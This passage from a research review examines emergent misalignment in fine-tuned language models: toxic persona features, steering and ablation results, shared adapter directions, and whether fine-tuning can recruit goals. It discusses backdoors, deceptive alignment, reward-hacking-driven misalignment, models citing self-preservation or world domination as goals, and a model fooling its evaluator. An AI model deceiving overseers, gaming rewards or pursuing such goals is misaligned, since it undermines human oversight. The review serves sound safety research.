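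The persona feature's activity rises with less bad training data than it takes to change the model's behaviour. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad. Misaligned answers appeared when the bad share reached 25% for subtly wrong health advice and 75% for code.

Fine-tuning can also undo the effect quickly. Wang and colleagues took a model made misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but 35 steps of four would be 140.) Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject seems to have stopped the assistant from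 adopting the persona without fully removing its habit of writing insecure code.

### Villains in four open models

GPT-4o's weights are not public. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the analysis on four open models, using publicly available sparse autoencoders. For each subject (medicine, law and computer security), they fine-tuned one copy of a model on subtly harmful answers and another on good answers. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes caused by the subject matter alone.

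After the harmful training, the models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after the good training. The harmful training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. But most of the 200 features that strengthened most in each model had no obvious connection to alignment. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions of the features, then steered the aligned models with each one.

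The table gives the highest misalignment rates, counting only cases in which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

| Model | Strongest feature, as the researchers labelled it | Steering | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
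| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 21.3% |

Each rate comes from 240 answers, so the gap for Llama is only four answers. Picking the best of many features and strengths also inflates the steering rates a little. But features chosen at random from the same 200, with a similar search over strengths, hardly ever produced coherent misalignment. Their best rates averaged 0.2% or less in the three models for which the paper gives averages, compared with 2–5% for the selected features.

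The 62% shows what the jailbreak feature can do when researchers amplify it strongly, but not how much the fine-tuned model relies on it. Subtracting features from the misaligned models is a better test of that reliance, and it gave mixed results. Subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations cut Gemma 2's misalignment to about 1% in all three subjects, but subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably suppress it. Adding features that the harmful training had weakened also reduced misalignment. Strengthening one for claims about being an assistant cut Llama's rate after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. An intervention can therefore remove a behaviour by overriding its cause, so a feature that can be used to suppress misalignment did not necessarily cause it.

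Among the features that Vetter and colleagues tested, how much fine-tuning raised a feature's activity also did not predict how much misalignment the feature could cause when used for steering.

They then asked what kind of text had produced these features. The models' training data isn't public, so they searched a million web documents from an open collection for the ones that most strongly activated 23 of the features. They found many descriptions of villains, including fan pages about fictional ones, and accounts of domination and abuse. The features for sarcasm responded to mocking and cynical writing on many subjects. This is only indirect evidence of where the features came from, because a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it.

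Fine-tuning on each feature's top 1,000 documents raised the feature's activity in 21 of 23 cases, but training on human-written villain text mostly made the models incoherent and did not reliably make them misaligned. Even after the researchers tidied the documents and paired them with suitable questions, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model with 32% incoherent answers. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, raised misalignment to 10.4% in Gemma 3 and 10.8% in Gemma 2, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents produced less misalignment.

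Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role rather than creating a new one. That would explain why activating the feature isn't enough and why the form of the examples matters so much. But the successful examples, unlike the failures, answer a user directly and are also phrased the way a language model writes. To show which of these differences matters, people would have to write similar answers themselves.

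### Nine adapters and many neurons

If different harmful datasets all draw on the same existing representation, they should change a model in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* with a very small intervention. They left the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct unchanged and trained only nine adapters, each of which changes the output of one weight matrix W from W**x** to

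W**x** + **b**(**a** · **x**).

A rank-one adapter computes a single number, **a** · **x**, from its input **x** and adds a multiple of a single direction, **b**. Nine such adapters were enough to make the model broadly misaligned.

Because each adapter reads only one number, the researchers could examine what each contributed. Six contributed to misalignment in general, and two specialised in misalignment within the subject of the training data. The model had therefore learned general and subject-specific misalignment partly separately, even though it was trained only on narrow examples. The researchers also extracted a direction for misalignment from one fine-tuned model and used it to remove misaligned behaviour from others, including models trained on different data with larger adapters.

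*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (2025) reports the same convergence in the weights. Fine-tuning on different harmful tasks changed the weights in similar directions, and models with weights between those of two misaligned models were also coherent and misaligned.

Convergence doesn't by itself show whether fine-tuning reuses an existing representation or builds a new one. Training runs that start from the same weights and require the same representation might build it in the same way each time. The evidence from GPT-4o is stronger on this point, because the toxic persona feature came from a dictionary of pretraining features and could cause misalignment in a model without any harmful fine-tuning.

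Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their base models neuron by neuron, which is possible because each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. They studied "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a known fault. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Others had emergent misalignment or had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and they built auditing methods that find the hidden behaviour from the weights. The directions that neurons add to the activations also steered models about as well as directions from trained methods.

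### What becomes of the old use

Fine-tuning often seems to leave an older function in place even after the behaviour it supported disappears. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In some cases the mechanism resembled a backdoor.

*Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* (Yisen Wang, 2025) describes something similar for safety training. Further training in reasoning can make models more likely to answer harmful requests. Removing neurons associated with reasoning sharply reduced the rate of harmful answers, while removing random neurons had no effect. The old safety mechanism was evidently still there, but the newer function was overriding it. A small adapter trained only on harmful requests could restore it without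 harming the model's reasoning, and the method also worked on models specialised for finance and medicine.

Unlike the duck's lactate dehydrogenase, which the heart still needs, these safety mechanisms may have nothing to preserve them if the later training includes no harmful requests. Longer training could then gradually remove them.

### Side effects through overlap

The persona explanation assumes that strengthening a persona helps the model fit its training data. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose that harmful features could grow even if they don't help, because their directions overlap with those of features that do help.

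In their derivation, fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the activations **h** along the direction **d** for insecure code:

Δ**h** ≈ α**d**(insecure)

Here α is the size of the push. The reading of any other feature *j* then changes by

Δ*f*ⱼ ≈ α **d**ⱼ · **d**(insecure).

For directions of length 1, this is α times their cosine similarity. If the direction for insecure code is (1, 0) and the direction for toxic language is (0.2, 0.98), their cosine similarity is 0.2. A push of 5 along the first direction adds (5, 0) to the activations and raises the toxic reading by 5 × 0.2 = 1, even though the model was not trained to raise it. With a cosine similarity of 0.05, the reading would rise by only 0.25, which a threshold in the next layer might well remove.

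This describes the change on text like the training data. Training changes weights, though, and the effect on a different prompt also depends on how similar the inputs are. If a layer computes **h** = W**x**, and **g** is the slope of the loss with respect to **h**, a training step of size η on input **x** changes its output on another input **x**′ by

Δ**h**′ = −η (**x** · **x**′) **g**.

If **x** · **x**′ is half of **x** · **x**, the push on the new prompt is 2.5 instead of 5, and the toxic reading rises by 0.5. Overlap between features can explain why toxicity rises along with insecure code. But it can explain why toxicity appears in answers to questions about wishes or money only if the inputs overlap as well. That is quite plausible for a chat model, since every conversation has the same format.

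Minegishi and colleagues tested the idea on five open models. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 100 features most closely associated with insecure code, and did the same for secure code and for toxic text. For each group of code features, they found each feature's highest cosine similarity to any toxic feature and averaged these values. They also fine-tuned the models on each kind of code and counted misaligned answers, of which the original models gave none.

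| Model | Cosine with toxic features: secure | Cosine with toxic features: insecure | Misaligned answers: secure | Misaligned answers: insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, the features for insecure code lie closer to the toxic features than those for secure code do. The cosines for secure code are roughly what chance would give. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space, the closest of 100 random directions to a given direction has an average cosine of about 0.05. Advice on health, careers and law showed the same contrast in that model, with cosines of 0.25–0.28 for incorrect advice and about 0.05 for correct advice.

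The amount of misalignment is harder to explain this way. It falls as the cosine falls within the Gemma family, but that comparison includes only three models, which also differ in size. Llama has by far the highest cosine but fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models. Across all five models, the correlation between the cosine for insecure code and the number of misaligned answers is only about 0.03. Secure code also caused 56 misaligned answers in Gemma 2 2B, more than insecure code caused in Llama, even though the cosine for secure code was at chance level.

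The researchers also used overlap to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half closest to the toxic features, and trained Gemma 2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57. When they removed a random half instead, there were 84, and when a language model chose which examples to remove, there were 59. The filter may have worked mainly by picking out the insecure code, because training on secure code alone had produced 56 misaligned answers.

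Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as primarily correlational, since they did not alter the overlap between features to see whether misalignment changed. The distinction between effects and functions suggests another test. If a persona feature grows because it lowers the loss, its new activity has a function, and blocking the feature during fine-tuning should make the bad advice harder to learn. If it grows only because it overlaps with something useful, blocking it should have almost no effect on that learning. Some features in a model could grow for the first reason and others for the second.

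### Evidence that fine-tuning builds something new

Many of these results come from methods that are better at finding reused features than new ones. Wang, Vetter, Minegishi and their colleagues all described the fine-tuned models with dictionaries of features learned before the harmful fine-tuning. Such a dictionary can show that an old feature has become more active, but it has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning created. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for new features with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from the original and fine-tuned models together.

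Mathematical work shows that fine-tuning can build a missing feature without disturbing the old ones. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, consider a task whose correct answer is a sum of *m* + 1 ReLU neurons:

*y* = max(0, **w**₁ · **x**) + … + max(0, **w**ₘ₊₁ · **x**)

Pretraining has found the first *m* sets of input weights. The network has one spare neuron, whose input weights are close to zero and point in a random direction. Fine-tuning has to turn this neuron towards **w**ₘ₊₁.

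They assume that the output weights adjust almost instantly, while the input weights change slowly. A neuron's direction then turns at a speed proportional to 1/(length of its input weights)². The slope of the loss is steeper when the input weights are short, and a step of a given size also turns a short weight vector further. If the trained neurons have input weights of length 1 and the spare neuron has input weights of length 0.01, the spare neuron turns 10,000 times as fast for a comparable error. It can therefore align with the new feature before the others have moved noticeably.

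Until the spare neuron has learned its direction, the old neurons' output weights shift to make up for the missing feature. They return to their correct values only as training finishes. With ten old features, a least-squares calculation for this set-up gives an initial increase of about 8% in these weights. An observer who stopped training early could mistake this temporary reuse of old features for the network's final way of meeting the new demand.

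The number of examples needed for fine-tuning grows in proportion to the number of inputs and doesn't depend on how many features the network already has. The same number isn't enough to train a network from a random start. Pretraining thus helps the network learn something that wasn't part of pretraining.

The proof relies on convenient assumptions: the features are at right angles, the network has a spare neuron, and the output layer learns much faster than the layer before it. Boursier and Flammarion note that training both layers at the same speed can substantially alter the old features. The result shows that construction is possible, but a language model with no idle neurons might behave quite differently.

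In real models, small changes in the activations can hide larger changes in the features. For *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The cosine similarity between activations before and after training was at least 0.96 throughout. When Chopra converted the same activations into sparse features with an autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer after training on logical inference.

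The two figures can be reconciled. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% as long as either vector. Activations can also share a large component that carries little information about the text. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but they are at right angles once the shared 10 is removed. A sparse autoencoder can detect such differences because it represents each set of activations with only a few features.

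A drop in similarity between sparse features could equally mean that fine-tuning built something new or that it strengthened or weakened existing features. Features for computer code changed during training on arithmetic and on logical inference, neither of which involves code, and Chopra suggests that these features provide general structure that other tasks can reuse. The evidence for this is weak. Code features made up 40% of those affected in a late layer after training on logical inference, but that is only four features out of ten.

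Reasoning training may reorganise a model without adding many new features. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared four base models with their reasoning versions, at sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence of written reasoning, compressed them into a short list of numbers **z**, and fitted a model that switches between a few hidden states. Each state *s* has its own rule for predicting the next sentence's numbers:

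**z**(next) = A(*s*) **z** + **b**(*s*) + noise

In all four pairs, the reasoning model's moves between states were further from random than the base model's. On a scale where 0 means every next state is equally likely, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.61 in the smallest pair and from 0.55 to 0.60 in the largest. Other changes were less consistent. The effective number of states rose from 2.6 to 5.3 in the smallest pair but barely changed for Llama 8B. Shuffling the sentences destroyed the pattern, and transferring the reasoning model's dynamics to the base model improved its performance on hard problems.

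A model can learn new transitions between states without learning new features. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct solutions strengthens structure the base model already had, because a model that stays with a coherent strategy for several sentences is more likely to reach the answer. They also cite findings that base models can sometimes match reasoning models when allowed many attempts. Venhoff and others, whom they cite as well, argue that training mainly teaches a model when to use its existing ways of reasoning.

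Part of the measured difference may also come from the text, because each model wrote its own reasoning and a base model's prose is likely to be less orderly than a reasoning model's. Harrasse and colleagues checked that the difference remained on problems both models had solved, but two correct solutions can still be written very differently. Giving both models the same text, as Ward and colleagues did, would show how much of the reorganisation comes from the models themselves.

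## Whether a goal can be recruited onto a representation with other uses

Fine-tuning seems to have put existing representations to new use for both backtracking and the toxic persona, but neither is clearly a goal. Backtracking is a way of reasoning, and the toxic persona is a kind of character. A goal is an internal representation of an outcome or standard, used to select actions that serve it across varied situations. Several other things can look like goals in a model's behavior, so evidence that fine-tuning recruited a representation as a goal has to rule them out.

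### What counts as a goal

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, but nothing inside the cap represents that outcome. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to distinguish a system's purpose from a goal the system pursues. It defines a system's behavioural objective as the one an observer would infer from its behaviour, and the mesa-objective as the one a trained system uses internally to choose among options. Behaviour in training may not reveal the mesa-objective. If every door in an agent's training mazes is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" predict the same behaviour, and only a maze with doors of another colour would distinguish them.

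Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-objective" only for systems that search through possible actions or plans. The definition of a goal above is broader, since a representation might select suitable actions without search.

A model can have a behavioural tendency without having a corresponding goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A habit of approaching keys would explain this even if the model had no goal of having a key.

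A model can represent an outcome without pursuing it. Arghal and colleagues could decode the rough location of the goal square from the model's activations, but that alone doesn't show that the model was trying to reach it.

A persona may have goals as part of its character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example from depictions of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that training encouraged this goal, and suspect the model supplied a typical secret for a fictional AI. A goal that belongs only to a persona should disappear when the model writes as someone else. Marks and colleagues leave open whether models have any agency beyond the persona.

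### Copying a standard or pointing to it

Suppose developers train a model to leave customers satisfied. Training might build this goal directly into whatever the model uses to choose actions, which Hubinger and colleagues call internalisation. But the model may already represent customer satisfaction in its world model, the part that predicts what will happen. Training could then make the model's objective point to that representation.

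A simple formula shows the difference:

score of an action = *r* × *s*(action)

Here *s* is the satisfaction that the world model predicts after an action, and *r* is the strength of its connection to choice. Suppose the world model predicts 0.8 for a refund and 0.5 for an apology. With *r* = 0, both actions score 0, so the prediction doesn't affect what the model does. With *r* = 1, the model offers the refund. If it later learns that customers prefer apologies, and *s* for an apology rises to 0.9, it switches to apologies without a change to *r*. A model with a fixed copy of the old standard would keep offering refunds until training corrected it.

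Raising *r* resembles the regulatory change that turned an enzyme into a crystallin, because in both cases an existing part gains a new use and can keep its old one.

A model can also know the standard without adopting it. It might satisfy customers only to avoid modification while keeping a different objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. They think this requires the model to have an objective that extends across training updates, know something about the standard that training enforces, and expect the threat of modification to end. They also note that an objective can't refer to a standard until the model represents it, and worry that a model that can represent the standard may become deceptive before its objective refers to it.

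Pretraining changes the order of events in that worry, because a language model learns about many human standards before fine-tuning begins, and possibly before it has any lasting objective that would give it a reason to deceive. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that pointing to a standard the model already represents may take less information than copying it. Choosing one of the 2.1 million features that OpenAI's researchers extracted from GPT-4o takes about 21 bits, since 2²¹ is roughly 2.1 million. A real connection needs more, because the weights must also encode how to read and use the feature, but writing out a detailed standard again could take far more than 21 bits.

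The argument that fine-tuning can recruit a goal in this way has three premises: networks represent outcomes and standards to make predictions, training can connect such a representation to action with small changes, and the network can still use the representation for prediction afterward.

### Representing outcomes in order to predict

In an example from Marks and colleagues, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. Predicting this seems to require some representation of what David is trying to achieve.

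Experiments on simpler concepts make it less likely that the model needs only familiar patterns of words, even though stories about rivals often go this way. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, and computed a direction for each emotion from the average activations. When they changed only the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain, the activity of the emotion directions changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello came to represent the state of the board, and used that representation.

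An emotion or a board position is different from an outcome that someone wants. There is strong evidence that prediction produces rich representations of situations and characters, but the evidence for separate, reusable representations of outcomes is mostly indirect.

### Connecting a representation to action

Small changes to a model can have broad effects on its behavior. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a rank-one adapter on one weight matrix was enough to cause emergent misalignment. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter has 8,192 adjustable values, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix.

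Training a model on descriptions can also change its actions. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When asked to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

The structure in a model before fine-tuning also seems to influence where the effects of fine-tuning appear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that overlap between a model's activations on training prompts and on test prompts, measured before harmful fine-tuning, could help explain how aligned its answers were afterwards.

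One objection to these examples is that they connect nothing new to action. A language model acts by writing text, and its representation of a character already affects the text it writes for that character. Fine-tuning may just make the assistant resemble a different character. Recruitment would then be easy, but the representation would have the same use as before, now applied to the assistant, as seems to happen with the toxic persona. A goal would be a new use if the model began to rank its own possible actions by a result it had previously only predicted.

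The backtracking experiment partly answers this objection, because it showed fine-tuning giving an existing signal a new effect. But as far as anyone knows, the backtracking direction doesn't represent an outcome. The premise is therefore well supported for habits and traits, but much less so for goals.

### Keeping the predictive use

Models seem to keep most of their features through post-training. Marks and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version. They also report that models use the same representations for the Assistant as for other characters.

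The emotion directions are the best example of both uses in one finished model. They respond to emotional passages in ordinary documents and also affect what the Assistant prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues offered the model pairs of activities from a list of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating that rises as the model chooses the activity more often. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that had chosen an activity half the time would then choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". The steering was strong, with added vectors half as long as a typical activation, so the results show that the directions can change preferences but not how much they normally affect them.

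Further training could still damage the predictive use. In the customer example, training that rewards refunds can strengthen the connection *r*, but it can also make the model overestimate how much refunds satisfy customers. Prediction and choice would then need different values of *s*, and a shared representation, like a protein with two conflicting functions, could not be optimal for both.

Prediction and choice need not conflict when they share a representation, because accurate predictions also help a model choose well. If the reward depends on whether customers are really satisfied, false predictions lead to worse choices and lower reward, so both uses favour the same value. If a careless grader rewards every refund, accurate predictions no longer increase the reward. Whether the representation is still used for prediction depends partly on what the reward measures, and on whether training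 still includes examples of the prediction task.

### Four tests for a recruited goal

A convincing case would meet four conditions:

- The representation existed before the training that made it a goal.
- It still serves its earlier use.
- Changing it changes which outcome the model pursues.
- The change works across situations that need different means.

A representation would match the duck's lactate dehydrogenase if it existed before being recruited as a goal and kept its old use. To count as a goal, it would have to control the outcome by whatever means the situation required. A thermostat's setting controls which temperature a room reaches, but it doesn't meet this requirement because the thermostat can only turn the heating on or off.

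### The maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) describes an early example of a representation that controls where an agent goes. The network, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, moved through mazes to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the two routes separated predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

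About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from another maze and looked at the network's most likely move where the routes separated. The move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place.

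Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations could also redirect the network, which then often headed for the matching part of the maze. This didn't work everywhere, and was less reliable far from the usual route to the top right. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

The edits worked in mazes that needed different routes, so they probably didn't just trigger a fixed sequence of moves. But they may have changed where the network represented the cheese as being, while leaving its goal of reaching the cheese intact. An edit that made the network seek a different object would be stronger evidence that its goal had changed.

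Nothing suggests that the channels had an earlier use. Saved copies of the network from early in training might show whether the channels tracked cheese before they influenced movement.

### Goals and plans in newer agents

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) looks for goals in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model for programming. It counts something as a goal only if the model commits to it before acting, can reach it by different means, and keeps representing it while acting. The researchers asked the model for programs with two to four steps, such as checking whether a list contained any palindromes, and identified 122 attention heads that carried information about the next step. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

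The researchers recorded the output of these heads three tokens before the code for a step began, then added it to a separate run of the same model. With no other information about the program, the model could describe the coming step about 90% of the time. When they moved the recording from a Python program to one in C++, it triggered the same step up to 96% of the time.

The goal representation seems to be rebuilt repeatedly rather than stored. Passing information from one token to the next uses up a layer, so a representation that forms around layer 40 of 64 could pass through at most 24 more tokens, yet the goal lasted for well over 30. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task description and comparing it with the code so far. This is supported by an experiment in which they changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the description, and the model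 wrote the substituted step in about 94% of cases. Changing the heads' information about progress worked only 57% of the time, compared with 3% for random heads, so part of the mechanism is still unexplained.

These goals come from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that training recruited them. But it suggests one way recruitment might work. A model that can already pursue whatever its prompt describes might need little further training to pursue a standard it represents for another reason.

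A plan differs from a goal because the same goal can lead to many plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes edits to the internal plan of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The edits made the agent form and carry out worse plans, but did not evidently change its goal.

Old goals can affect how an agent learns new ones. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained many of them again on a second object. They then offered the agents pairs of objects and gave each object a score, so that

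probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent even in situations they had never seen in training.

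Preferences from the first stage lasted through the second. When the two objects shared a feature, such as shape, the agents valued that feature more. They also valued the second object's other feature much less than they would have without the overlap. Training seems to have met the new demand partly by strengthening an existing preference. We would expect this if new goals reuse old ones, but these results concern behaviour and don't identify a shared representation.

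### Do misaligned personas have a goal?

A model with a single harmful goal should behave consistently, unless it has a reason to hide the goal. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asking each resulting model whether it better fitted a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one.

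Models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet when asked each test question ten times, these models gave at least one harmful answer to 65–97% of the questions. When the insecure-code model had to identify its own answer from a pair, it picked its own harmful answer only 14% of the time.

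In preliminary measurements, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model, so training could change one without much effect on the other. This suggests a simpler explanation than deception for why a harmful model describes itself as aligned. Deception also wouldn't explain why the same model gives openly harmful advice.

Misaligned models that do report their misalignment don't name a consistent goal. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) lists world domination, collecting all data and self-preservation among the answers to a question about what goal a model would pursue if no one controlled it. These sound more like a stock villain's goals than one particular goal. A better test would give a misaligned model many tasks in which the same outcome, such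 as gaining control of a computer system, required different actions, and check whether it kept working towards that outcome.

### The tests applied

| Representation | Existed before? | Still serves an earlier use? | Changes the outcome pursued? | Works by different means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking direction | yes, in a closely related form | unknown, because its earlier use is unknown | no, it changes how the model reasons | not shown |
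| Toxic persona | yes | probably | it changes the character of answers, with no single outcome | broad effects, but no common aim |
| Cheese channels in the maze network | not shown | no earlier use known | partly, by changing the destination | yes, in many mazes |
| Emotion directions in Claude | probably | yes | it changes preferences between activities | not shown |
| Goal heads in the coding model | not shown, and the goals come from the prompt | not shown | yes | yes, in two programming languages |
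| Sokoban plans | not shown | not shown | no, it changes the plan | not shown |
| Goal location in GPT-OSS-20B | not shown | not shown | not shown | not shown |

None of these cases passes all four tests. The best evidence of reuse is for habits, characters or emotions, while the cases with the best evidence of control over an outcome have no known earlier use. This doesn't show that recruited goals are rare, since none of the experiments was designed to apply all four tests.

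One experiment could test whether a goal can be recruited onto a representation that has other uses. Researchers would find a representation that a base model uses to predict some outcome, then fine-tune the model to bring that outcome about. After that, they would check that the model still predicts the outcome as well as before, edit the representation, and see whether the model pursues something else on tasks that need different methods.

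### What sharing would imply

If a goal shares a representation with a prediction, removing the goal may damage the prediction. In the customer example, setting *r* to zero removes only the goal, but deleting *s* removes both the goal and the prediction. The model would then be worse at judging how customers will react, even when it isn't trying to please them.

No one has observed a goal being recruited onto a representation with other uses, as no known case passes all the tests. Researchers could look for a similar effect by subtracting the toxic persona direction from the model's activations. If the model also uses that direction to predict what unpleasant characters will say, the model's loss should rise more on text about those characters than on other text.

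Training on the predictive use might also shift the goal. There is evidence of a similar effect on behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying what the training text said about AI. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of hypothetical situations. With ordinary training text, a model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up roughly 1% of the training text, lowered this to 9%. Documents about misaligned AIs raised it to 51%.

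The documents about good behaviour also reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions that they didn't cover. The documents about bad behaviour had no effect on those questions. After identical post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs chose fewer misaligned actions than the ordinary model. So what a model learns to predict about AIs can affect what it does, but not always by making it act like the AIs described. The test measures choices between two written options, and Tice and colleagues did not trace those choices to a shared representation of a goal.

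Changing what a model associates with an action can also change how later training affects the model. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others in which models learned to cheat on their training tasks and became broadly misaligned. Pretraining-style documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character eliminated the misalignment.

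A goal that shifts with the model's knowledge could be useful or dangerous. A goal that points to what customers really want improves as the model learns more about them, but if the goal points to what an evaluator will approve, the model may start trying to fool the evaluator as it gets better at predicting approval.

Sharing could also make a goal harder to find. Searching for features whose activity has risen, as Wang and colleagues did, works if fine-tuning makes a representation active in new places. But a representation that gains influence over action might be only as active as before. Researchers would then have to compare what later layers do with it before and after fine-tuning.
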